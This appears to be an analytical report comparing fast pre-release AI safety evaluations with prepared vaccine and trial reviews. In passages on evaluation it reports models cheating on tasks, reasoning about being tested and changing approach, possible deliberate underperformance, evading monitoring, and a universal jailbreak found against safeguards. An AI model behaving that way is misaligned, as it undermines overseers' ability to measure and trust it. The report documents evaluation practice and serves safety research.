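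It also isn't clear how far the finding extends. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found the same steady rise, with no plateau. On a set of health questions, however, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. Larger budgets seem to help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see if it works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cautions that a plateau may come from the test setup rather than the model.

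A hurried cyber test with a small token budget can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe, because if the success rate is still climbing when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

### Elicitation, expert attack and human studies

Automated runs can reuse prompts and tools written for an older model, but better elicitation for the new one can change the result a great deal. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that supplies a model's tools and organises its work) as with the standard one. A review that had time to test only the standard scaffold would have missed this improvement.

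Experts also attack the safeguards and look for bad behaviour that the standard tests don't cover. In its early account, AISI said that tests with some manual elicitation and expert attack take one to two weeks, and thorough ones take several weeks. It starts the longer tests only if the quick ones find something concerning or surprising. The quick tests are becoming less useful for deciding which models need the longer ones. Opus 4.6 scored about 100 per cent on one of Anthropic's standard cyber tests, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress. When a test gets that easy, reviewers rely more on expert judgement to reach a verdict.

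Adding people speeds up a review only where the work can be done in parallel. One team can attack the cyber safeguards while another tests the model's conduct, but within one line of attack, experts choose each attempt based on the last. Automated audits can have the same limit. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an automated investigator launch 20 auditing agents at once, collect their findings, generate 20 new directions and start again, about 50 times. Two hundred agents could have explored more directions in each round, but each round would still have had to wait for the previous one.

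Experts can find serious flaws in safeguards quickly. AISI often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6. But if experts find nothing in two days, they can't easily tell whether the safeguards are strong or whether a third day of testing would have exposed a flaw.

The minimum time is hardest to reduce in studies with human participants. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. Adding participants makes the result more precise but doesn't shorten the time each person needs to do the task. Researchers can design the trial and recruit people beforehand.

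They can also start before the model is finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes running uplift trials and expert attacks on an earlier snapshot of the model because this work takes longer. Anthropic then compared the two versions on automated tests and was confident that the snapshot had performed as well as the released model. This approach relies on those tests, which could miss a difference that appears only when people use the model. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on such stand-ins, but says that how similar the two versions must be is an open scientific question.

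### Analysis and the decision

Analysts have to decide what the recorded results mean, and this can't be fully automated. For example, METR estimates the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some attempts, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR's standard rule was to count them as failures, but it didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Writing a rule in advance avoids an argument about method, but someone still has to judge whether the result makes sense.

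AI can do much of the reading. METR used a model to check 789 GPT-5 runs for signs of deliberate underperformance and found no clear evidence of it. But people who read some of the runs noticed that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach. In an exercise with models that Anthropic had deliberately made misaligned, the company needed human reviewers as well as raw scores to tell some of the dangerous models from merely erratic ones. More reviewers would speed up the human review, as long as they already know what to look for.

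The decision involves no experiments, so how long it takes depends mostly on the organisation's procedures. At Anthropic, specialist teams write a report on the model's capabilities, a separate team criticises the report, outside experts comment, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy decide. Naming deputies and agreeing pass marks in advance would shorten such a process.

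Pass marks save the most time when the result is clear. If a model scored below certain benchmark thresholds, Anthropic could easily rule out that it could automate a junior researcher's work, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those thresholds. The company fell back on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could automate that work. A minister with one day to decide may face a similar borderline case and have fewer people to ask.

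### How long evaluators have had

Most published review windows are short. METR got an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025. Its work on GPT-5 that summer took three weeks, according to OpenAI. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note. AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 began on 13 November 2025 and lasted eight days, and Anthropic released the model on 24 November. For Opus 4.6, AISI had three working days.

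AISI used those 3 days to test only whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It had already tested Opus 4.5 for this, so it probably didn't have to build its tests from scratch. It found no sabotage, but cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and had not tested other risks.

Apollo received one version of the same model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, at most 12 days before the release on 5 February. It saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial new experiments. Because these would have taken a long time to develop, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. It asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended.

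Apollo's prepared tests stopped being informative when the model recognised them. Apollo then needed time to invent new ones, which nobody could have prepared in advance. Anthropic reported the outcome openly and released the model based on other tests, so the default for this unfinished check was release.

Testing windows are harder to find for the models of late 2026. METR described its access to GPT-5.6 Sol in detail but didn't say how long it lasted, and no figure seems to have been published for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two longer exercises, from February to March and from August to October 2026. A longer window before release would not answer every question. METR doubts that conventional testing before release can ever establish whether models are just learning to evade a company's monitoring, because finding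 out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, reportedly uses the same figure for substantially new systems. METR had less time than that with GPT-5 (three weeks, or about 15 business days), as did AISI with Opus 4.6 (3 days).

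According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can usually apply existing tools and find obvious weaknesses, but they rarely have time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build scaffolds for the particular model or repeat failed tests. However, a long window can delay the release and take up the developer's staff time, and the model may change so much in 20 days that the evaluators will have tested the wrong version.

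### From 25 days to 8

In the earlier example, a government wanted a network-defence model within 10 working days, but ordinary review took 25. The table divides those 25 days among the review steps and shows how much time preparation might save. All figures are illustrative.

| Step | Ordinary review (working days) | Prepared review (working days) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and security terms | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
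| Connecting the test software | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Automated runs | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Elicitation and expert testing | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Analysis | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Decision | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **25** | **8** | **17** |

Access and software account for 9 of the 17 days saved. The evaluators lose no testing time, because they do the same work earlier. Once the access terms are settled, the ordinary review takes another 20 working days, which happens to match the Code of Practice. The 30-day federal window contains about 21 working days, so the review would just miss it unless the parties agreed the terms before the window opened.

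The steps in the table form a critical path, since each waits for the one before it. Work outside that path doesn't delay the review as long as it finishes before somebody needs the result. For example, an uplift trial of 15 working days adds no time if researchers already ran it on an earlier snapshot of the model. If they start it only once the finished model is connected, the prepared review takes 18 working days: 1 for setup, 15 for the trial, and 2 for analysis and decision. The government would then miss its deadline by 8 days, however fast the other tests were.

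The eight days also cover only the time to reach a verdict, which may be a refusal. If the experts find a serious flaw on day 5, the developer has to repair it and the testers have to check the repair, and the two days left before the deadline may not be enough for both.

Expert work takes 6 of the 25 days in the ordinary review and 4 of the 8 in the prepared one. Its share rises from about a quarter to half because preparation cuts the other steps more sharply, from 19 days to 4. An official who wants a result in 5 days will therefore try to cut expert time first, since halving all the other steps would save only 2 of the 3 days needed.

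The invented figures from the previous section give a rough estimate of whether that cut is worthwhile. If delay costs $20 million a day and $600 million is at stake, a day of testing is worth its cost when it raises the chance of finding a serious flaw by at least 3.3 percentage points. Removing three of the four expert days saves $60 million, but the expected loss exceeds that saving if the chance of finding the flaw drops by more than 10 points, say from 45 per cent to below 35.

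Whether it would drop that far is uncertain. AISI considers it a key open question how far quick tests can replace slower ones, and where they can't. Evaluators could study this on models that are already public by recording what their experts had found after one, four and ten days.

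## The 100 Days Mission and what it prepares in advance

Pandemic planners face a similar problem on a longer timescale, because people die while a vaccine goes through steps that each take weeks. The 100 Days Mission is their best-known plan for doing as much of that work as possible before an outbreak. It began with a report to the G7 in 2021, during Britain's presidency, and G20 leaders later endorsed it. It aims to have three things within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat: an approved rapid test, a first treatment authorised for emergency use, and an authorised vaccine that manufacturers are ready to produce in bulk. The UK government's *100 Days Mission First Implementation Report* contains a roadmap for each and provides for an annual review by the G7's chief science advisers.

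The vaccine timeline comes from CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) uses COVID-19 as its baseline. The SARS-CoV-2 genome became available on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December. According to CEPI's *What will it take?*, a vaccine after 100 days would have arrived in April, when the world had recorded about 2 million cases instead of almost 70 million. In *100 Days Mission*, Victor Dzau of the US National Academy of Medicine cites an estimate, from a CEPI-backed Imperial College model, that this could have saved more than 8 million lives. Authorisation alone would not have saved them, and CEPI expects production to be the bottleneck once a roll-out begins.

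### Where the days would come from

The developers of COVID-19 vaccines had already cut much of the waiting between steps. In ordinary vaccine development, about 12 months go by while one team hands over to another or a committee waits to meet. CEPI found that this fell to less than three weeks. Pfizer had its trial data clean and final within 22 hours of the last entries, a job that typically takes three to six weeks. These savings did not reduce the evidence, and an AI review saves time in a similar way by settling access terms and naming deputies beforehand.

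CEPI and the consultancy McKinsey interviewed 46 people from companies, regulators and other organisations, and estimated that a developer who copied the best practice at every stage would need 250 to 300 days. Reaching 100 days would therefore require a different kind of process.

| Stage | COVID-19 vaccines | Best existing practice | 100-day path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory work and first batch | 9–14 weeks | 5–7 weeks | about 5 weeks |
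| Early human trials | 13–19 weeks | 13–15 weeks | about 8 weeks |
| Large efficacy trial (phase III) | about 16 weeks | about 15 weeks | after first authorisation |
| Filing and regulators' review | about 5 weeks | about 3 weeks | about 1 week |

Even with the best existing practice, the human trials take 28 to 30 weeks, or roughly 200 days. Preparing the laboratories and regulators therefore can't bring the total down to 100 days if all the trials must finish before the first authorisation. The 100-day path moves the efficacy trial to after that authorisation, which accounts for about 105 of the 226 days saved.

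Much of the rest comes from work done before the outbreak. Fewer than 30 virus families are known to cause disease in humans. CEPI wants researchers to develop prototype vaccines against representative members of the most dangerous families, using platforms such as mRNA that can be adapted to a new target. If a suitable prototype exists, designing the new vaccine could take as little as two days. Manufacturers would keep factories "warm", meaning staffed, running and able to switch products quickly. Hospitals and laboratories on every continent would belong to trial networks with trained staff, common protocols and lists of volunteers. Regulators would review the unchanging parts of each platform once and keep the results in a master file. They would also agree in advance which trial designs they accept and how much risk they tolerate in outbreaks of different severity. CEPI estimates that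 this regulatory preparation would save about a month.

Other steps would overlap. Animal toxicology studies would run alongside the first human trial instead of before it. This is defensible only if earlier vaccines on the same platform have a good safety record. Manufacturers would start large-scale production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. This would save about two months, and if the vaccine failed, the loss would be mainly money. Regulators would read trial data as they arrived, so they would have about a week's work left at the end.

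The plan's eight-week trial would provide less evidence than a phase III trial, which normally counts how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill. The short trial would instead measure the immune response, such as antibody levels, and record early side effects. Regulators would then authorise the vaccine only for the people at highest risk, and extend its use as further results came in. A short trial can miss side effects that are rare or appear late. It also needs an immune marker that reliably predicts protection, known as a correlate of protection, and there may not be one for a new virus. The eight-week timeline is also based on a single-dose vaccine. If people needed a second dose four weeks after the first, half of the trial would be over before they got it.

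Authorising a vaccine on an immune marker is an expedited review, in the sense used for AI, only if regulators decided before the outbreak that the marker is good enough for a first authorisation. If they lower the standard during the outbreak, they are waiving the efficacy trial and asking for it later, much as Article 46 of the EU AI Act allows a conformity assessment to be postponed. Russia and China authorised COVID-19 vaccines on immune data in the summer of 2020, but none of the regulators that the World Health Organization (WHO) classed as stringent did so.

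CEPI acknowledges that its estimated time savings come mostly from interviews rather than from observing the work, that they depend on many organisations coordinating closely, and that it did not fully assess the trade-offs between safety and efficacy. It recommends using the fast path only if science has first removed the most serious risks. The schedule also has little slack. CEPI allows about five weeks for the first stage but elsewhere estimates that producing trial batches takes five to seven weeks. At seven weeks, the whole path would take 112 days.

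### What was ready by January 2026

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, a temporary body that tracks the mission, publishes an annual progress report. The fifth and most recent, the *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), includes a scorecard compiled with the research group Impact Global Health. The report concludes that the 100-day target is not yet achievable in many areas.

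Coverage varies greatly by disease. H5N1 bird flu has six approved diagnostic tests and 18 vaccines, but no treatment designed for it has reached human trials. Stockpiles hold general flu drugs whose effectiveness against current strains is uncertain. Marburg virus and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever have no approved products, and Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever and chikungunya have no approved medicines. Hantaan virus, which the secretariat added to the scorecard this time, has no approved products and none in human trials. All three experimental treatments for MERS, a coronavirus disease related to COVID-19, are no longer in active development. Across all these diseases, only one vaccine candidate, a children's vaccine against mpox, moved into phase III in the period covered.

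There has been little progress on the parts of the plan that would make a short trial acceptable. The secretariat found no newly agreed correlates of protection in the past year, and no new use of the US rule that lets regulators rely on animal data when human efficacy trials are not feasible. Trial networks are growing but are unevenly spread. Of the roughly one thousand African trials in the scorecard, 407 were in South Africa. Regulators have made more progress, and nineteen are taking part in a pilot of a shared system that lets several countries review the same application in parallel.

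The missing correlates suggest that pandemic preparedness is a science problem as well as a funding problem, since CEPI attributes them partly to gaps in biologists' understanding of immunity. Jimmy Rosen, who heads the antiviral research initiative READDI, instead calls preparedness "a funding problem, not a science problem" in the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026).

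The funding problem is real. According to Dzau, the US government provided 60 per cent of all funding for these tests, treatments and vaccines between 2014 and 2023. In the 2024 financial year it was the largest funder for ten of the scorecard's 13 diseases and provided nearly all the funding for Marburg and MERS. Research funding for COVID-19 fell by 18 per cent that year, to $1.5 billion, and funding for the other priority diseases, excluding the two newly added ones, fell by 29 per cent. Funding for treatments fell the most, by 63 per cent in 2023 and another 39 per cent in 2024, which left it at less than a quarter of the 2022 amount.

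Vaccine funding fell less, by 8 per cent, but only because the US agency BARDA spent $382 million more while industry spent $342 million less. In August 2025 BARDA cancelled 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million. Britain, France and Germany have also announced cuts to aid or global health research, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat sees no other government replacing the lost money. The 2024 figures predate all these cuts, so the next scorecard will probably be worse.

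There has been some progress on having money ready when an emergency begins. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, approved up to $50 million within 33 days of the WHO's declaration of an mpox emergency in 2024. That is fast by usual standards, but it would take up a third of the 100 days. Gavi has since helped set up a global mpox vaccine stockpile, which Gavi's *How a new global mpox vaccine stockpile could help the world respond* describes as a long-term mechanism for outbreaks.

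The secretariat is due to close in March 2027. CEPI and the other funders will continue their own programmes, but as of January 2026 nobody had agreed who would take over the scorecard. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, another body that monitors gaps in preparedness, was due to end in late 2026. The secretariat wanted a United Nations meeting in September to support a single, lasting monitoring system. Without a successor, governments could let their preparations lapse and the public would find it harder to notice.

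### From vaccines to AI models

Of the mission's preparations, trial networks carry over to AI best. A review team with signed access agreements, security clearances and written test protocols is the counterpart of a hospital that can enrol volunteers as soon as a vaccine arrives. The secretariat warns that factories without routine production lose the skills they need in a crisis, and trial sites have to find other work between outbreaks. AI reviewers may find it easier to stay in practice, because developers release models so often that a standing team would rarely be idle.

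Testing snapshots of a model during training is an AI counterpart to rolling review. Vaccine regulators have an advantage, because the vaccine stays the same throughout the trial, whereas a snapshot may differ from the finished model.

Vaccine factories kept ready for an emergency correspond loosely to computing power reserved for tests. But in the network-defence example, the AI model already exists on day 1, and the developer can copy it almost at once. Most of the 100 days for a vaccine go on making and testing it, so a minister has little to gain by waiving the regulator's final week of work. Waiving the review of an AI model could put it into use that afternoon. Ministers will therefore be more tempted to grant a waiver, and saving a few days in the review matters more.

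Prototype vaccines resemble AI test suites prepared for a class of hazard, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. In both cases, specialists prepare for a category of threat because they can't know which particular threat will appear. Biologists can list their categories more easily, because there are few virus families and the members of each share features that a vaccine can target. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI model could be dangerous. Test suites also go out of date as models improve, as Anthropic's cyber tests did.

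Even for viruses, knowing the family isn't always enough. Vaccines against Zaire ebolavirus existed when its relative, Bundibugyo virus, caused a large epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026. By mid-September, the epidemic had more than 7,200 confirmed cases and there was no licensed vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026).

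A prototype vaccine is also an early version of the remedy, whereas a test suite only checks a product that someone else has built and does little to speed up repairs.

The platform master file is harder to copy for AI. Regulators can reuse their earlier work on an mRNA vaccine because most of the product stays the same and the effects of changing the rest are fairly predictable. AI reviewers could likewise reuse their work on the software around a model, such as its filters, access controls and monitoring. Reusing their work on the model itself is harder, because further training can change its abilities and behavior in ways that the earlier version's test results don't reveal.

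Both fields also hope to replace a slow test with a quick one that predicts its result. The early immune marker serves this purpose for vaccines, and AISI's forecasts from short test runs would do so for AI. Researchers have to show beforehand that the quick test predicts the slow one's result, and this work is among the least finished parts of the preparation in both fields.

#### What a finding of nothing means

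A vaccine maker has to show that its product works, so if a trial is too small or too short to show any benefit, the regulator has no grounds to authorise the vaccine. AI safety tests are meant to find dangers, so a test that finds nothing counts in favour of release, even if that is because the testers ran out of time. Cutting the test short therefore tends to hold a vaccine back and let an AI model through. Vaccine safety checks have the same weakness, since a trial that ends early may miss a harmful side effect. But vaccine makers generally can't sell their product without authorisation, while most AI developers can release a model whether or not the tests are finished.

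A fast AI review could follow the vaccine rule and require positive evidence before release. For example, testers could plant known flaws in a copy of the model and check whether they can find them with their methods in the time available. If they missed most of the planted flaws, a clean result on the real model would not be enough to pass it.

Viruses also behave the same way whether or not researchers are measuring them, even though they evolve and a new variant may escape a vaccine. A trial protocol published years ahead can therefore still work. Evaluation awareness makes this harder for AI tests, and a published test may become useless if developers train a model on text that includes it. AI evaluators need to keep some of their prepared tests secret and set aside time to write new ones, so preparation saves less time.

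#### Who starts the clock

A pandemic response can formally begin when the WHO declares an international emergency, and funders can tie the release of money to that decision. The starting point is still less exact than the mission's name suggests. CEPI counts 326 days from the publication of the genome to the first COVID-19 vaccine, but the WHO declared the emergency 19 days after publication, on 30 January 2020, which makes the count 307 days from the declaration. The secretariat cares less about which trigger planners choose than about whether it starts actions they have already agreed on.

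Nobody has the job of declaring that an emergency justifies a faster AI review. Executive Order 14409 has no provision for such a declaration, and a minister who wants a model quickly has an incentive to call the situation urgent. A country could give the decision to an official who isn't asking for the model, or tie it to an existing step such as the declaration of a national cyber emergency. Once an emergency was declared, the agreed response would be to call in reviewers and computing power while keeping the minimum checks in force.

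Pandemic planners also know what kind of product they will need, and regulators know what to ask about a vaccine even when the virus is unknown. Different AI emergencies could call for very different systems. A government under cyberattack would want a model good at finding software flaws. A government facing a new virus might want one that can help design vaccines, which reviewers would probably rate as dangerous in biology. The two reviews could share contracts, staff and computing power, but they would need different specialists and minimum checks.

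## Whether prepared medical reviews were fast and sound

The 100 Days Mission is still mostly a plan, and in January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat warned that the systems for rapid activation remain under-tested. A few smaller preparations have been used in real emergencies, in Uganda, the European Union and Britain, and they saved a lot of time. It is harder to tell how sound the faster work was, partly because the people who did it also wrote most of the accounts.

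### Uganda's two Sudan virus outbreaks

Sudan virus causes a form of Ebola disease that has no licensed vaccine. Uganda declared an outbreak on 20 September 2022. *From reactive trials to regional vaccine sovereignty* (Ugwu, Ugwu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outbreak caused 164 cases and 77 deaths. The WHO and the Ugandan government planned a ring vaccination trial, in which teams trace each patient's contacts and compare, for example, "rings" of contacts vaccinated at once with rings vaccinated later.

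According to a timeline from WHO Africa, the trial team was ready on 21 November, and the Ugandan authorities and the WHO completed their approvals on 25 November. The first doses arrived on 8 December, 79 days after the outbreak was declared. The team therefore waited four days for approval and another 13 for vaccine. UN News' *Uganda declares end of Ebola virus outbreak* reports that more than 5,000 doses had reached Uganda by the time the outbreak ended in January 2023, but nobody had received one.

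The Ugandan researchers kept what they had built and used it in 2025, as Muttamba, Bosa and colleagues describe in *Implementing an intra outbreak ring vaccination clinical trial for Sudan Ebola virus* (2026). The table shows days from each declaration.

| Step | 2022 outbreak | 2025 outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and regulatory clearance | day 66 | day 1 |
| Trial team ready | day 62 | day 2 |
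| Vaccine available | day 79 | already in the country; released on day 3 |
| First participant | none | day 4 |

The protocol had received its approvals in 2022, and the researchers had kept it up to date. The vaccine had been in cold storage in Uganda for two years. Up to 100 staff who had trained for the 2022 trial took a refresher course and went out in six teams. The sponsors had allowed Makerere University Lung Institute, which ran the trial, to spend its own money until theirs arrived.

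In those four days, the ethics and regulatory boards still had to clear the trial for immediate use. They also approved an amendment adding a smaller study of laboratory safety results and immune responses. The manufacturer helped check the stored vaccine's temperature logs, since two years in a freezer could have spoiled it. This was an expedited review in the sense used for AI, because the boards could still have refused.

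Luck also played a part. A shipment of 2,160 doses of this vaccine from the nonprofit developer IAVI had reached Uganda on 17 December 2022, too late for that outbreak (IAVI, 2022). According to IAVI (2022), the doses existed because the drug company Merck had made a batch years earlier, frozen it and forgotten it until the 2022 outbreak prompted a search.

The four days also cover only the time it took to start the trial. The trial was meant to test whether the vaccine prevents disease, but the outbreak was too small to show this. The outbreak ended on 26 April 2025 after 14 cases and four deaths. The researchers had formed at least 17 rings by late February, according to IAVI (2025), but Muttamba and colleagues reported no efficacy result in September 2026.

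The trial had little chance of showing that the vaccine protected people, because there were so few cases. The government had already confirmed nine by 12 February, nine days after the first vaccination, which left at most five later ones. Suppose all five had occurred in rings still waiting for the vaccine, and that the two groups were equally large. A useless vaccine would produce that split by chance roughly one time in 32, or (½)⁵. With three cases, it would do so one time in eight. Real data would be weaker evidence still, because people in the same ring infect one another, so their cases are not independent. The trial could still show how people's immune systems responded and whether a team could run such a study in the field.

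A trial of treatments in the same outbreak was still waiting for national approval when the vaccine trial was already under way, according to *Public health round-up*, a news column in the WHO's Bulletin with case figures up to 12 February. The column gives no reason for the delay, but the contrast suggests that a country's general readiness is not enough and that each study needs its own approvals in advance.

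The time Uganda saved corresponds to the nine days spent on access and test software in the hypothetical AI review, which preparation cut from 25 days to 8. The Ugandan team's work did not shorten the trial itself.

### Europe's mock-up flu vaccines

The European Union had prepared for a flu pandemic by reviewing vaccines before anyone knew which strain they would have to contain. A company could submit a core dossier on a "mock-up" vaccine, made by the same process and with the same composition as the future pandemic vaccine, but with a different flu strain. Nearly all the trial data came from vaccines against H5N1 bird flu, to which most people have no immunity. Once a pandemic began, the company would apply to replace the strain, and regulators would assess only what had changed.

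This relies on two assumptions set out in the European Medicines Agency's *Explanatory note on scientific considerations regarding the licensing of pandemic A(H1N1)v vaccines* (2009). They are that people's immune response to the mock-up predicts their response to the same vaccine with the new strain, and that the mock-up's side effects predict the new version's side effects. Regulators had some basis for both assumptions from decades of experience with seasonal flu vaccines, whose strains change regularly.

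The H1N1 swine flu virus appeared in April 2009, and the WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. Three companies filed their strain changes on 22 September. The agency's scientific committee recommended two of the vaccines, Pandemrix and Focetria, on 24 September and the third, Celvapan, on 1 October. The European Commission authorised the first two on 29 September and Celvapan on 6 October.

Before its two-day review, the committee had been reading the data for some time in two-week cycles, as the companies produced them. The companies applied formally only when the committee considered the data sufficient. They had also started production before the committee finished, so review wasn't the only thing holding up the vaccines. In its *Pandemic report and lessons learned* (2011), the European Medicines Agency doubted that it could have gone any faster, given how long flu vaccine takes to make.

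Two other vaccines had no mock-up authorisation and took an emergency route, which cut the agency's standard assessment from 210 days to 70. They were authorised in March and June 2010, at least five months after Pandemrix. Some of that gap may be due to when the companies were ready to apply, so it may overstate how much time the mock-up files saved.

The files had the least data on the groups that mattered most in this pandemic. Between 500 and 5,000 people had received each mock-up vaccine in trials, and most were adults. H1N1 mainly infected the young, with nearly 80 per cent of confirmed cases in people under 30. The agency had little data on children and pregnant women when it authorised the vaccines, so its early advice on using the vaccines was limited. It filled some of the gaps within weeks.

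### Narcolepsy after Pandemrix

At least 30.8 million people in the EU received Pandemrix. Data from some countries later showed that vaccinated children and adolescents had an increased risk of narcolepsy, a lasting disorder in which people fall asleep suddenly during the day. The agency restricted the vaccine's use in young people in 2011, according to its later statement (Bionity, *European Medicines Agency reviews hypothesis on Pandemrix and development of narcolepsy*). Researchers were then still looking for the cause.

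Would a longer review have caught this? If a side effect strikes a share r of the people who get a vaccine, the chance that a trial with n vaccinated people includes at least one case is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If the risk of narcolepsy were 1 in 20,000 vaccinated children, a figure chosen only for illustration, a trial of 5,000 children would have a 22 per cent chance of including at least one case. The trial would need about 60,000 children to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Even then, the investigators might dismiss one case as coincidence, since some children develop narcolepsy without vaccination. Doctors also may not diagnose it until long after a trial ends.

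The trials had far fewer children than that. Regulators could have studied the same files for the full 210 days without adding any children to the data. More time would have helped only if it had been used to run much larger trials in children or to watch what happened in countries that vaccinated first. Either would have left European children without this vaccine during a pandemic that mostly infected the young.

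So Pandemrix is weak evidence for or against fast review. Both fast and slower review would have missed this harm, so the case doesn't show how many other harms only fast review would miss. Better preparation might have reduced the damage, for instance by collecting more data on children beforehand, or by planning to vaccinate adults first when a file has little data on children. The agency concluded that future mock-up files should cover all the groups likely to need the vaccine.

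The agency had said in September 2009 that only widespread use would reveal rare reactions. It required a safety study of 9,000 people for each vaccine, monthly reports from the companies and special attention to neurological disorders. At the invented risk above, a study of 9,000 people would have had only a 36 per cent chance of including at least one case of narcolepsy, even if all of them had been children. The problem emerged only in national data on many more people, and the mass vaccination was over by the time of the 2011 restriction. The agency's verdict that its safety monitoring had been effective covers the period up to March 2010, before the restriction.

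Monitoring after release could work faster for an AI model than for a vaccine. A developer can search its logs for a newly discovered problem and switch the model off for everyone within hours, whereas nobody can take back an injection. But narcolepsy affected a small number of people and nobody was trying to cause it, while attackers will search for an AI model's failures. If a safeguard fails on one request in 20,000, they will look for that request and repeat it as often as they like, so a failure too rare for a short test to find may become common soon after release.

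### Britain's sleeping studies

Britain prepared studies, rather than a product, for a future pandemic. During the 2009 pandemic, its funders had hurried to commission research, and some studies finished too late to influence treatment. One study already funded in 2008 reported within weeks of the first British cases. In response, the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) funded a set of studies in 2012 that would be ready in advance. The researchers obtained permissions, arranged access to data, ran pilots where they could and then put the studies into "hibernation", as Simpson, Beever and colleagues explain in *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (2019).

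The best-known sleeping protocol came from ISARIC, an international consortium for research on severe infections, and the WHO. It tells hospitals which information and samples to collect from patients with a dangerous new infection. Its designers wrote it without knowing which infection that would be and without assuming that a diagnostic test would exist. *Features of 20 133 UK patients in hospital with covid-19* (Docherty, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers activated it on 17 January 2020, two weeks before Britain reported its first confirmed COVID-19 patient. By 19 April they had enrolled 20,133 patients in 208 hospitals, about a third of all COVID-19 admissions in England, Scotland and Wales.

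The data came quickly, but many records had gaps, and hospitals enrolled fewer patients when staff were busiest. When Docherty and colleagues published in May, they could not say how far their patients differed from those not enrolled, and a third of their patients had still been in hospital at the last count. The study showed early on that older people, men and people with obesity or chronic disease were more likely to die, but it couldn't show which treatments worked.

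Before COVID-19, researchers had prepared a trial to test whether a low dose of the steroid dexamethasone helped adults in hospital with pandemic flu, and kept it dormant until it was needed. Doctors had used steroids widely in the 2009 flu pandemic, but observational studies linked them to more deaths. According to Lim, Meakin and colleagues in *Improving readiness for recruitment through simulated trial activation* (2017), an unprepared steroid trial that year started after the peak and recruited 26 of the 438 patients it needed. In 2020 the dormant trial became, in effect, the dexamethasone arm of RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments. RECOVERY recruited its first patient within two weeks of the WHO's pandemic declaration on 11 March. By June it had shown that dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator, and the National Health Service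 adopted the drug immediately.

Here, preparation improved the evidence as well as the speed. Without a trial, doctors would have had to choose between giving an unproven drug and withholding one that worked. Trials can enroll patients quickly during an emergency, but only while it lasts, so a trial that starts late may never produce an answer.

Simpson, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio*, counted eight of nine studies as activated for COVID-19, but some of these still needed review. A study of how to sort patients in emergency departments went through a fast ethics and regulatory check because its protocol had changed, and a Scottish project on the effects of medicines and vaccines was still waiting for ethical and privacy permissions when they wrote. The ninth study never started because it relied on a household health survey to collect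 blood samples, and the survey's fieldwork was cancelled because of social distancing. The study's designers knew in 2019 that they depended on the survey continuing through a pandemic, but had no substitute ready.

The studies also needed maintenance during hibernation. Hospital administrators regularly tried to close them because no patients were joining, and researchers had to explain each time what hibernation meant. One study lost coverage as family doctors moved to different record software. The NIHR had to pay for laboratory staff to train in a specialised blood test at a WHO partner laboratory.

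### When the preparation doesn't fit

These preparations worked because the people who made them knew what kind of product they would have to test. European regulators knew flu vaccines, the Ugandan team had stored the product it would use, and dexamethasone was an old drug with familiar side effects. Each group had also allowed for change, whether a new strain, an amended protocol or a different virus. In 2018 the British researchers were asked to adapt their flu studies to other new infections, which proved essential two years later.

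The Bundibugyo epidemic of 2026 shows what can happen when an outbreak differs from the one prepared for. It affected the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, and health authorities announced it on 15 May, 15 months after Uganda's four-day success. Bundibugyo virus is related to Sudan virus, but no vaccine against it had entered a human trial. On 13 October, 151 days after the announcement, the main vaccine trial was still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) records the first dose on 26 October.

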